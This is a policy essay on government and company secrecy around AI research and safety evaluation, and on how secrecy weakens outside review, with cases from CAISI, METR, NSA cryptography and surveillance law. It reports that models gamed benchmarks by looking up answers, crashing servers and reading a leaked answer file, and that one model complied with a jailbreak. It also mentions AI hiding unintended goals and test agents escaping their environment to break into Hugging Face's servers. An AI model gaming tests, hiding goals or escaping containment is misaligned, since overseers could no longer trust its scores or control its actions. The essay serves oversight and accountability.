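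The advice to withhold details lasted just over three months. In a separate pause, flu researchers promised in January 2012 to stop the experiments for 60 days and did not resume for about a year, which gave governments time to write new rules for reviewing risky research. Nobody knows whether the short delay in publication prevented any harm. The plan to redact the papers failed mainly because the board recommended it before anyone had set up a way to share the details with the scientists who needed them.

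The lack of a similar channel to ordinary engineers caused trouble again with the encryption discoveries of 2026.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Mark and Scher's study gives the most detailed recent plan for classifying AI research under American law. They call research classification a sound policy but do not say that it should be a priority. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still listed strong protection for algorithmic secrets as an open research question.

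The draft treaty goes further than secrecy and would ban some research outright. Under its Article VIII, an international body would sort sensitive AI research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish. Inspectors could interview researchers and track where former AI scientists work. The ban would apply only to work that brings superintelligence materially closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, so a model for diagnosing disease would be exempt. The version of Article VIII on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, is much broader. It would restrict any improvement to the methods behind the most advanced models, including improvements that only make the models cheaper to run.

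A treaty that China joined and complied with would answer the objection that American secrecy does nothing to stop Chinese research. But a treaty cannot override the First Amendment, so an American scientist could still ask a court to strike down the ban on publishing.

The idea closest to official policy is narrower. The NSA was reportedly considering a clearance requirement for AI researchers who work on cryptography. American courts enforce the secrecy agreements that come with a clearance much more readily than they silence people who never agreed to secrecy. The NSA could therefore bind the staff of the leading companies without a new Atomic Energy Act, if those companies accepted the requirement. The agreements would not bind a professor without a clearance who made the same discovery.

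## What is lost when outside scientists cannot check the work

Any rule that keeps AI research secret also keeps out most of the scientists who could find mistakes in it. Publishing a result exposes errors, lets other people repeat the test, lets later researchers build on the method, and gives outsiders grounds for trusting the result. The few people allowed to read a secret evaluation can still find errors, repeat the test, and build on the method, but everyone else has no grounds for trusting the result.

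### What readers could do with CAISI's evaluations

CAISI published several evaluations in 2025, the year before officials reportedly told it to stop. In September it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. It then reported that some models had been cheating on its tests. In December it published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3.

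To find the cheating, CAISI built a tool that searched the records of past tests for tasks a model had solved in a way the testers did not intend. One of these tests was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that ask a model to find a secret string of text. The puzzles come from old competitions, and people had posted solutions online. OpenAI's GPT-5 found answers online three times, and its older o3 model did so once. Another test, CVE-Bench, asks a model to attack a server through a particular known flaw. GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead it sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the automatic grader counted this as a success. CAISI also admitted that it had accidentally left the answer to a Cybench puzzle in a file that the models could open, and they found it.

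Readers can use these counts to correct the published scores. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking scored GPT-5 at 73.5% on Cybench and Anthropic's Opus 4 at 46.9%. If the three lookups came from the same test runs, removing them would lower GPT-5's score by at most 7.5 percentage points, since three puzzles are 7.5% of the benchmark's 40. GPT-5 would still be far ahead, unless CAISI's tool missed many other lookups.

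Readers can also dispute CAISI's conclusions. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematical tasks. Both models scored 40% on Cybench, but Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench and DeepSeek 36.7%, which a critic might call more than a modest improvement. A defender could reply that the cheating report covered only 15 CVE-Bench tasks. On a test of that size, the gap is about two tasks, and models had already found loopholes in several of the 15. Neither argument would be possible if CAISI had published only its conclusion.

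An outside laboratory could repeat part of the work, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and many of the benchmarks are public. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. A sceptic could try a similar jailbreak on the same model. Outsiders could not repeat the tests on CAISI's private benchmarks, although there are separate reasons to keep test questions private.

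In the Kimi report, CAISI reused the methods it had described in the DeepSeek report, so it could put seven models in one table. It warned readers not to compare the new scores on its test for Communist Party propaganda with the old ones, because it had since added questions to the test.

CAISI found the cheating itself, and a closed team could have done the same. But outsiders had helped CAISI work out what to look for. Users of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, had reported that models could read later fixes in a project's history. CAISI searched its own records for this and found a few cases where Opus 4 had looked at later changes, though never at the official solution. CVE-Bench's developers had also closed several loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt their changes. A classified team could have read this published work, but it could not have shared its own findings with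 outsiders.

Trust matters most when the government has an interest in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of the DeepSeek evaluation that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The scores support him on hacking, where the best American models solved 66.7% of CVE-Bench and 73.5% of Cybench, compared with 36.7% and 40% for DeepSeek V3.1. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the scores were much closer, at 90.2% and 89%. If Lutnick's statement had been the only evidence, a sceptic could reasonably have dismissed even the part that was true.

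### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

Secrecy would do more harm if it covered the development of the most capable models and not just the tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued this in the AI Futures Project's 2025 piece *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announced a new ability three to nine months after developing it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer while they used it to automate their own research, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown.

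Kokotajlo argues that under such secrecy, only a few dozen people would be responsible for working out whether the AI was safe. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts, because any of them might leak. He worries most about an AI that has acquired unintended goals and tries to hide them, since missing even one such failure could be catastrophic.

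It is uncertain whether so few people would know. Kokotajlo accepts that a company could hardly hide an AI that had to learn from millions of conversations with customers. But the encryption weaknesses of 2026 show that companies and agencies can keep an important discovery within a small group for months.

His next premise is that these few people would have the same biases. Those who had approved the safety measures would want to believe that the measures worked and that they had not taken huge risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but have much less to gain than company employees from moving fast. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but was writing in a personal capacity. Outsiders have biases too, since a scientist can build a reputation by finding fault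 with a famous company, but they are less likely to overlook the problems that the company's staff overlook.

Kokotajlo also expects rivals to learn about the work despite the secrecy. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its work from Congress but not from Soviet spies. If AI secrecy failed in the same way, American scientists and voters would know less about the project than the Chinese government. The premise that rivals will find out is more convincing for a model's abilities than for its weights, which are easier to guard. Secrecy might also keep the work from a small competitor that has no spies.

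The last premise is that secrecy would concentrate power even if the AI turned out to be safe. The people in charge could use the AI to take over the government or, less drastically, ask it how to avoid a trial for their earlier reckless decisions. Better safety tests would not solve this problem, because it does not depend on any fault in the AI. Publicity would help only if somebody outside the group could act on what they learned.

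Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race to build AGI, and that the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He had also hoped to prevent abuse by making sure good people built AGI first, but now thinks even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

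Kokotajlo's reply to the fear of a faster race is incomplete, because a better training method will help a rival get further even if it is already working as hard as it can. Whether openness speeds up competitors therefore depends on what the company publishes. Kokotajlo argues that most of what test scores and safety arguments reveal is either already known to China or of no use to it in going faster. That is plausible, but it does not cover the evidence behind a safety argument, which may include details of how the company trained the model.

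He proposes a compromise in which companies keep the weights secret but publish the scores of their best internal models and explain in writing why they think those models are safe. The companies would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to the models used internally. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the safety arguments and looking for hidden faults, though he says he is not confident in any particular set of policies.

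### How much extra reviewers help

A large group of outside reviewers can be more likely to find a flaw than a few insiders, even if each outsider knows less about the model. Suppose five experts inside a secret project review a model with a serious flaw, and each has a 10% chance of spotting it. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.9 to the power of 5, or about 59%, so they find it about 41% of the time. If the company instead publishes its evidence and a hundred outsiders review it independently, each with only a 3% chance of spotting the flaw, the chance that they all miss it is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%, so they find it about 95% of the time.

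Outsiders have an advantage only if enough of them review the report. It would take 18 outsiders at 3% each to do better than the five insiders, and publishing a report does not guarantee that 18 competent people will study it closely. More reviewers will also raise more mistaken objections, which somebody has to sort through.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose that they all share an assumption, such as a belief that a certain test cannot be fooled, and that it keeps every one of them from finding half of all serious flaws. To keep each reviewer's overall chance of finding a flaw the same, suppose that each is twice as likely to spot one of the other flaws.

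| Reviewers | Each one's chance of spotting the flaw | Found if they are independent | Found if a shared assumption hides half of all flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 insiders | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| 100 outsiders | 3% | 95% | 50% |

The larger group loses much more, because if all the reviewers share the assumption, adding more of them cannot raise the chance of finding the flaw above 50%. The outsiders are still more likely to find it, but they lose most of their advantage.

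Adding people who think differently can therefore help more than adding experts of the same kind. If the project added ten more insiders with the same skill and blind spot, its chance of finding the flaw would rise from 34% to 48%. If it instead added ten people from another field who did not share the assumption, each with only a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the project's chance would rise to 60%.

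This partly supports Kokotajlo's argument. His premise about shared biases matters at least as much as the number of reviewers. A large group of AI researchers who trained at the same few universities and companies would help less than an equally large group with more varied training. However, the percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how often an outside reviewer spots a serious flaw in a frontier model.

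### Two mysteries in cryptography

Cryptography offers a better test of these ideas, because outsiders eventually learned the truth about some of the NSA's secret work.

In the 1970s the US government adopted an encryption standard called DES, which IBM had designed with advice from the NSA. The cipher scrambled messages using eight fixed tables of numbers. IBM and the NSA would not fully explain how they had chosen the numbers, and critics suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in them. Critics also objected that the 56-bit key was too short. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a machine costing $20 million could try every possible key in about a day.

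The suspicion about the DES tables was wrong. Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained that the IBM team had known about the attack in 1974 and chosen the tables to resist it, then kept quiet after talks with the NSA. According to an internal NSA history, since declassified, the agency helped strengthen the tables but also pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56.

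The critics were right that the Data Encryption Standard (DES) key was too short. Each bit removed from a key halves the number of possibilities, so a 56-bit key is 256 times easier to guess than a 64-bit one. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

Outsiders could check whether the key was long enough, since its length was public and the arithmetic was simple, but they could not judge the tables without knowing the attack the tables were meant to resist. The secrecy benefited the United States by keeping a powerful code-breaking method out of the open literature for about 15 years. But other designers did not know to protect their ciphers against it. When Biham and Shamir published the method, they used it to break several of those ciphers, including one from NTT, the Japanese telephone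 company.

The reviewers who worked in secret did not get everything right either. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack, and better tables would have made DES more resistant to it. The designers had either missed this attack or not thought it important.

The second mystery concerned several elliptic curves that the NSA supplied for a federal standard adopted in 2000. A public formula generated each curve from a long number called a seed, which was supposed to stop anyone from choosing a weak curve on purpose. But if the NSA secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could have tried millions of seeds until it got a weak one. The agency never explained where the seeds came from, so nobody could rule this out. One of its employees had recalled that they came from a joke phrase. People spent years trying to guess it, and the cryptographer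 Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had solved the puzzle in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from a computer's clock, and Valsorda reproduced the result. This origin makes deliberate sabotage much less plausible, because anyone using the generator had far less room to pick a convenient number. It does not show that the curves are safe, and if Valsorda is right about the NSA's advisory of December 2026, some of them are now weak anyway.

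The suspicion had lasted about a quarter of a century, although the NSA could have ended it with a short note when it supplied the seeds. People had good reason to take such suspicions seriously, because the NSA's secrecy made it hard for outsiders to tell its honest work from its sabotage. In 2006 NIST published a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that the NSA had promoted. The following year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret way to predict its output. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the agency had planted such a weakness.

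These cases also show a limit to the argument for openness. In the 1970s the NSA knew far more about ciphers than university researchers did, and its private judgement about the tables was better than their public one. A few excellent reviewers can judge better than a larger group that lacks the necessary knowledge. But no government agency has a comparable lead in judging whether an advanced AI is safe.

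### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

A company can withhold evidence from outsiders without classifying anything. On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because AI that helps build better AI could advance the field much faster than governments or safety researchers expect.

METR had unusual access. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team amounted to two and a half full-time people, fewer than the five insiders in the calculation above.

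METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. But Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained in the report that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

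Outside statisticians can still check and dispute part of the argument. METR analyzed Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores, and estimated that the index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

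Outside scientists cannot check the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists the absence of any clear bottleneck as one of METR's two central conclusions, and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors.) This conclusion matters a great deal for forecasts, because a bottleneck such as a shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Review by people with other views is most useful for evidence this ambiguous.

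The redactions also fell short of a standard Cotra had proposed six weeks earlier. She accepted that outsiders would have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but wanted them to see enough evidence to judge the hard scientific questions for themselves. She also pointed out that competitors mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, because antitrust law and rivalry make private exchanges difficult.

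METR's access exposed something that outsiders could not have found. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot but had not yet doubled the pace. Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its best estimate there was slightly less than double, and it suspected that even this was too high but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the confidential report. The difference mattered because a doubling was part of Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

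The public text was enough for some outside judgement. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from it, without having seen the unredacted report, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

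A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, calling this "a trade-off". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a reason for not publishing the evidence did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, the committee could question the company better, but other scientists still could not test the analysis.

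For a scientist who wants to check the bottleneck analysis, Anthropic's redactions have the same effect as classification. The arrangement was more open in one respect, because METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A reviewer with a security clearance may be unable to disclose this information.

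### Whether internal review is enough

Defenders of secrecy can reply that classified programmes have their own reviewers, who often see more than any outsider would. America's two main nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, check each other's work and take some professional pride in finding each other's mistakes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a similar case for company secrets. The company argues that it cannot publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors, so it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish reasoned conclusions.

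Internal review has sometimes worked well on serious questions. Before the first atomic test, physicists in the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated in secret that it would not, and they were right.

Internal review of classified work failed badly in 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers were among the best weapons physicists in the world, but they shared a wrong assumption, and adding more people who believed it would not have helped. Outside physicists might have questioned it, though nobody can be sure.

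Internal review is most convincing when reviewers have reliable methods and regularly find out whether they were right. Weapons scientists could rely on the laws of physics and, for decades, frequent test explosions. Researchers who study whether people could lose control of an advanced AI have neither reliable methods nor regular feedback, and Cotra points out that they have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

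Secrecy rules can also weaken the review itself. The need-to-know rule may keep a cleared expert in one agency from reading another agency's results, and reviewers who depend on a programme for their jobs or access have a reason not to press unwelcome objections. Careful management can reduce both problems. But if reviewers publish only their conclusion, outsiders cannot tell a thorough review from a lenient one, and a company or agency that wants an easy review can choose reviewers who are likely to be lenient.

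## Secret rules, Congress and the courts

Voters cannot judge how officials use a power if they cannot read the rules for using it. Lawyers call a rule "secret law" if it binds or steers people in practice but the public cannot read its text or the government's official interpretation of it.

### Secret law, secret facts and secret operations

Most government secrets are facts or operations, such as a spy's name or a plan to tap an embassy's phones, rather than laws. They don't change what anyone outside the government may do. A rule about whose phones officials may tap is different because it decides what the government can do to people who have never heard of the rule. Democracies normally publish such rules and hide only the operations. For example, citizens can know that the police need a warrant to search a house without knowing whose house they will search next.

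Officials can also keep law secret without classifying it. In October 2026 a federal appeals court partly revived a claim that FEMA, the US disaster agency, relies on "secret rules" when deciding on disaster relief, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*.

FOIA is supposed to prevent secret rules. It requires agencies to publish their general rules and policies, and an agency may not use an unpublished rule against someone who had no notice of it. But the act's exemptions, including the one for classified information, also apply to this duty to publish.

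The Moynihan Commission, which warned about overclassification in 1997, also argued that secrecy is a form of regulation that controls what people may know rather than what they may do. Before an agency limits pollution, it usually has to publish a draft and take comments, and a company that thinks the limit is excessive can sue. People cannot object to secrecy in this way because they don't know what information is secret or how much of it there is. The commission concluded that Congress should set the principles of classification in a statute instead of leaving them to presidents, but Congress never passed such a statute.

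### Whether the review threshold is secret law

Under Executive Order 14409, officials classified the threshold for reviewing an AI model, and they have not published the framework for the review. Whether the threshold and framework count as secret law depends mostly on how voluntary the review is.

A supporter of the order can argue that a threshold for a voluntary review is not law. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the system as an "early look" at powerful models that creates no mandatory licence. Developers have the same legal duties whether their models are above or below the threshold, and any developer can ask where its model falls. On this view, the threshold resembles the formula the US tax authority uses to choose which returns to audit. The authority keeps the formula secret so that people cannot tailor their returns to avoid an audit, and few would call it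 secret tax law.

The tax comparison works well for the threshold but badly for the rest of the system. A taxpayer selected for audit by the formula can read the tax code, argue with the auditor and go to court, whereas a developer can read the framework only if officials choose to share it, and no public rule explains how to contest the result.

The review also looks less voluntary in practice than on paper, as the June shutdown of Anthropic's models suggested. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing to obtain the framework, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic only ninety minutes to comply with the June directive. A company that refuses a review also risks its reputation, according to a commentary on Mondaq, a legal analysis site. VandeHei compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime".

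Publishing a rule lets the people it affects follow it and lets everyone else judge whether it is fair. If officials only tell a developer privately that its model is covered, the developer can partly follow the rule, but the public cannot judge it. The threshold alone is closer to a secret fact, like a test question. The framework and the criteria for choosing trusted partners are more like secret law, because they affect how long a company waits and which of its customers get access first. If officials have rejected models, as VandeHei reports, the standard they used was in effect law for those developers.

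### The secret reading of the phone-records law

An earlier case shows how secret law can survive even when judges and members of Congress know about it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress let the FBI ask a special surveillance court for business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The text of this law, section 215 of the Patriot Act, was public. The court met in secret and normally heard only the government's side. In 2006 the government persuaded it that phone companies' calling records were relevant in bulk because investigators might later search them for a terrorist's contacts. Companies then gave the NSA daily records of the numbers, times and lengths of their customers' calls, but not their content.

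The intelligence committees in Congress knew about this interpretation. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" and angry when they learned of the government's secret interpretation of the law, but he could not say what it was. Congress renewed section 215 that year. The administration had written an explanation for all members to read, but the House intelligence committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House.

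In June 2013 Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders to the press. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a customer of the phone company named in the order, sued within days. The leak made the lawsuit possible. Four months earlier, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was watching them.

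A district judge rejected the ACLU's claim, but in May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 did not authorise the programme. The judges held that "relevant" could not cover everything that might one day be useful. They also rejected the argument that Congress had approved the government's interpretation by renewing the law, because many members and the public had not known about that interpretation. The following month Congress passed a law ending the bulk collection and requiring the government to release significant opinions of the surveillance court, at least in summary.

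The interpretation had been secret for seven years when it leaked, and critics persuaded an appeals court to reject it less than two years later. Other judges upheld the programme after the leak, and the Supreme Court never ruled, so the appeals court's decision does not prove that the surveillance court was careless. But the surveillance court had heard no opposing arguments, and it did not write a full opinion defending its interpretation until August 2013, after the leak.

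Officials could reply that publishing the interpretation would have revealed the operation, because a notice that section 215 covered everyone's calling records would have led terrorists to stop using phones. This is a real difficulty, although the federal privacy and civil liberties board later found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. The rules of the AI review are easier to publish without exposing the operation, because the government has already announced that the review exists. Publishing how long a review takes or how to appeal would not reveal testing methods.

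The ruling also suggests caution about treating Congress's silence as approval of the AI review, because members cannot endorse a framework they have not read.

### Who checks the executive

When the public cannot see what the government is doing, others have to check the government on the public's behalf. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, calls them "surrogates" in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. The traditional ones are Congress, the courts, the executive's own lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers.

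#### Congress

Members of Congress can receive classified information because of their office, without a background investigation. But executive branch officials largely decide what to show them, and few of their staff hold the highest clearances. At a classified briefing, a senator may have to judge a technical programme without the aides who normally suggest questions, and cannot ask an outside engineer afterwards whether the answers made sense.

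A member of Congress who learns something alarming at a classified briefing cannot simply tell voters about it. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a hearing. But their chamber can still punish them, and officials can become less willing to brief them.

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told an open hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He gave the head of the NSA as his source. An unnamed official later told Finley that the model had found some weaknesses within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The NSA declined to comment, so outsiders could not tell which account was right.

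The public knows little about what Congress has learned about AI in closed sessions. Nobody publishes a full list of classified briefings, and the details of any AI briefings in 2025 remain largely unknown. The best-known example dates from July 2023, when defence and intelligence officials gave all senators a classified briefing on AI and national security.

On 14 September 2026 the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, asked for another classified briefing. He wanted officials to tell all senators how they were testing powerful models, restricting technology transfers to China and preparing for cyberattacks that use AI, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). It is unclear whether the briefing took place. The request suggests that most senators had not yet heard a full account of the new review system more than three months after Trump ordered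 it.

Two days later, senators were due to attend a private briefing by outside experts that Senator Bernie Sanders had organised. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra of METR. Outside experts usually cannot describe the government's secret tests, but senators can repeat what such experts say and ask other scientists to check it.

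Senators also have little first-hand experience to draw on when they question officials. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that their offices can use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate.

No visible change followed in the next few weeks. Bipartisan talks on an AI safety bill had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Some Republicans also wanted closer scrutiny, including Senator Todd Young, who pressed the White House for more AI oversight and warned of attacks on hospitals and electric grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). On 6 October Democrats were still asking for the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). As the minority party in both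 chambers, they could not subpoena documents on their own.

#### Courts

Judges can review a government action only if somebody knows about it and can show that it caused them harm. The shutdown of Anthropic's models was obvious to its customers, and a company called Legion LegalTech sued the government within eleven days. If officials quietly reject an unreleased model, only the developer is likely to know, and it may not want to sue an agency that will review its next model.

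Even when a case reaches court, judges usually give a lot of weight to officials' predictions of harm, because they doubt their own expertise in national security. To protect state secrets, the government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence or sometimes to dismiss the whole case.

Judges do not always accept a claim of secrecy right away. In April 2026 a federal court in Washington let the Commerce Department withhold proposals to add foreign companies to its export-restriction list, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions*. The judge ruled for the department on its renewed motion, after both sides had filed further arguments, because the department had identified specific harms from disclosure, such as exposing the targets of foreign intelligence. The people who requested the records could not read them to test those claims.

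#### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

An inspector general is an independent investigator inside an agency who reports both to its head and to Congress. Inspectors general who oversee the intelligence agencies can read classified files, which gives them a large advantage over outside critics. But senior officials can block some investigations on national security grounds if they inform Congress, and the president can dismiss an inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

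Intelligence employees and contractors can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. Employees may approach the committees directly only after telling the inspector general and getting instructions on how to do so securely. The process can fail if the agency's head refuses to cooperate. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it urgent and credible. Employees who suffer retaliation can appeal within the government but generally cannot sue.

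The definition of an urgent concern includes serious abuses and violations of law but excludes disagreements about policy. An NSA analyst could therefore probably use this channel to report that officials had rejected a model to favour its competitor, but probably not to complain that the threshold was far too high. An engineer at an AI company can use it only if the company is a contractor for an intelligence agency.

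#### The double black box

Deeks argues that AI weakens all these checks. A secret agency is already a black box to outsiders, and an AI model is often a black box even to its users, who cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. An agency that relies on such a model becomes what she calls a double black box. *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's extract from her 2025 book, says that the agency's lawyers may not know which factors the model weighed, investigators may not know whom to blame for a mistake, and officials cannot explain a recommendation they do not understand.

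Technology simpler than AI has already caused such problems. Deeks recalls that the intelligence director's office once misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked and so misinformed the surveillance court. She thinks secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, though she does not assume that officials act in bad faith.

Her argument is mainly about agencies that use AI themselves, for instance to choose military targets. Reviewing a company's model is somewhat easier, because officials can test it many times before anyone relies on it. But they may still not know why it behaved dangerously, and outsiders cannot see which tests they ran. A senator overseeing the rejection of a model would have to judge whether the test measured a real danger and whether officials applied the result fairly.

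Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk uses of AI in national security, modelled on the covert action statute, and suggests a joint committee on AI with a permanent expert staff. She would also rely on less traditional surrogates, including foreign allies and technology companies, because they see some of what the government hides.

Anthropic publicly disputed the reasons for the June directive, and more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration to oppose it, Finley reports. Their letter described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but not uniquely so. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, though the letter may not have been the reason. Outsiders could not have organised a similar protest against a rejection they had not heard about.

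### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests for the rules to the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export-control office and two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covers the framework's complete text, participants and legal basis, as well as records about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the government had set up under the same executive order. Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified tests or threshold. It also did not send a request to the NSA, which can withhold almost anything about its activities under a separate law.

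Agencies normally have 20 working days to respond, but Protect Democracy asked for a faster answer. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". After three weeks, no agency had released anything, and the three other than ONCD had not addressed the substance of the requests, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026).

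Such delays are common. The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported a backlog of 144 FOIA requests in the third quarter of the fiscal year, although it had received only 13 new ones. Federal agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025, and their backlog was the largest ever, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. It called the review system a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and asked a federal court in Washington to order the agencies to release the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. GOLD EAGLE depended on a law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, and that law was due to expire the same day unless Congress extended it. New models were appearing every few weeks or months, so officials might apply the rules several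 times before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

Protect Democracy contrasted this secrecy with the response to an attack in July, when AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research published an analysis based on about 1,300 records of the AI agents' activity. Evaluators working to prevent similar attacks cannot find out whether the government's review tests for that risk.

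#### What the government released and withheld

Within two weeks, OSTP released the first 132 pages of records, nearly all of them redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they showed little except that two senior officials had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, GOLD EAGLE's terms for AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

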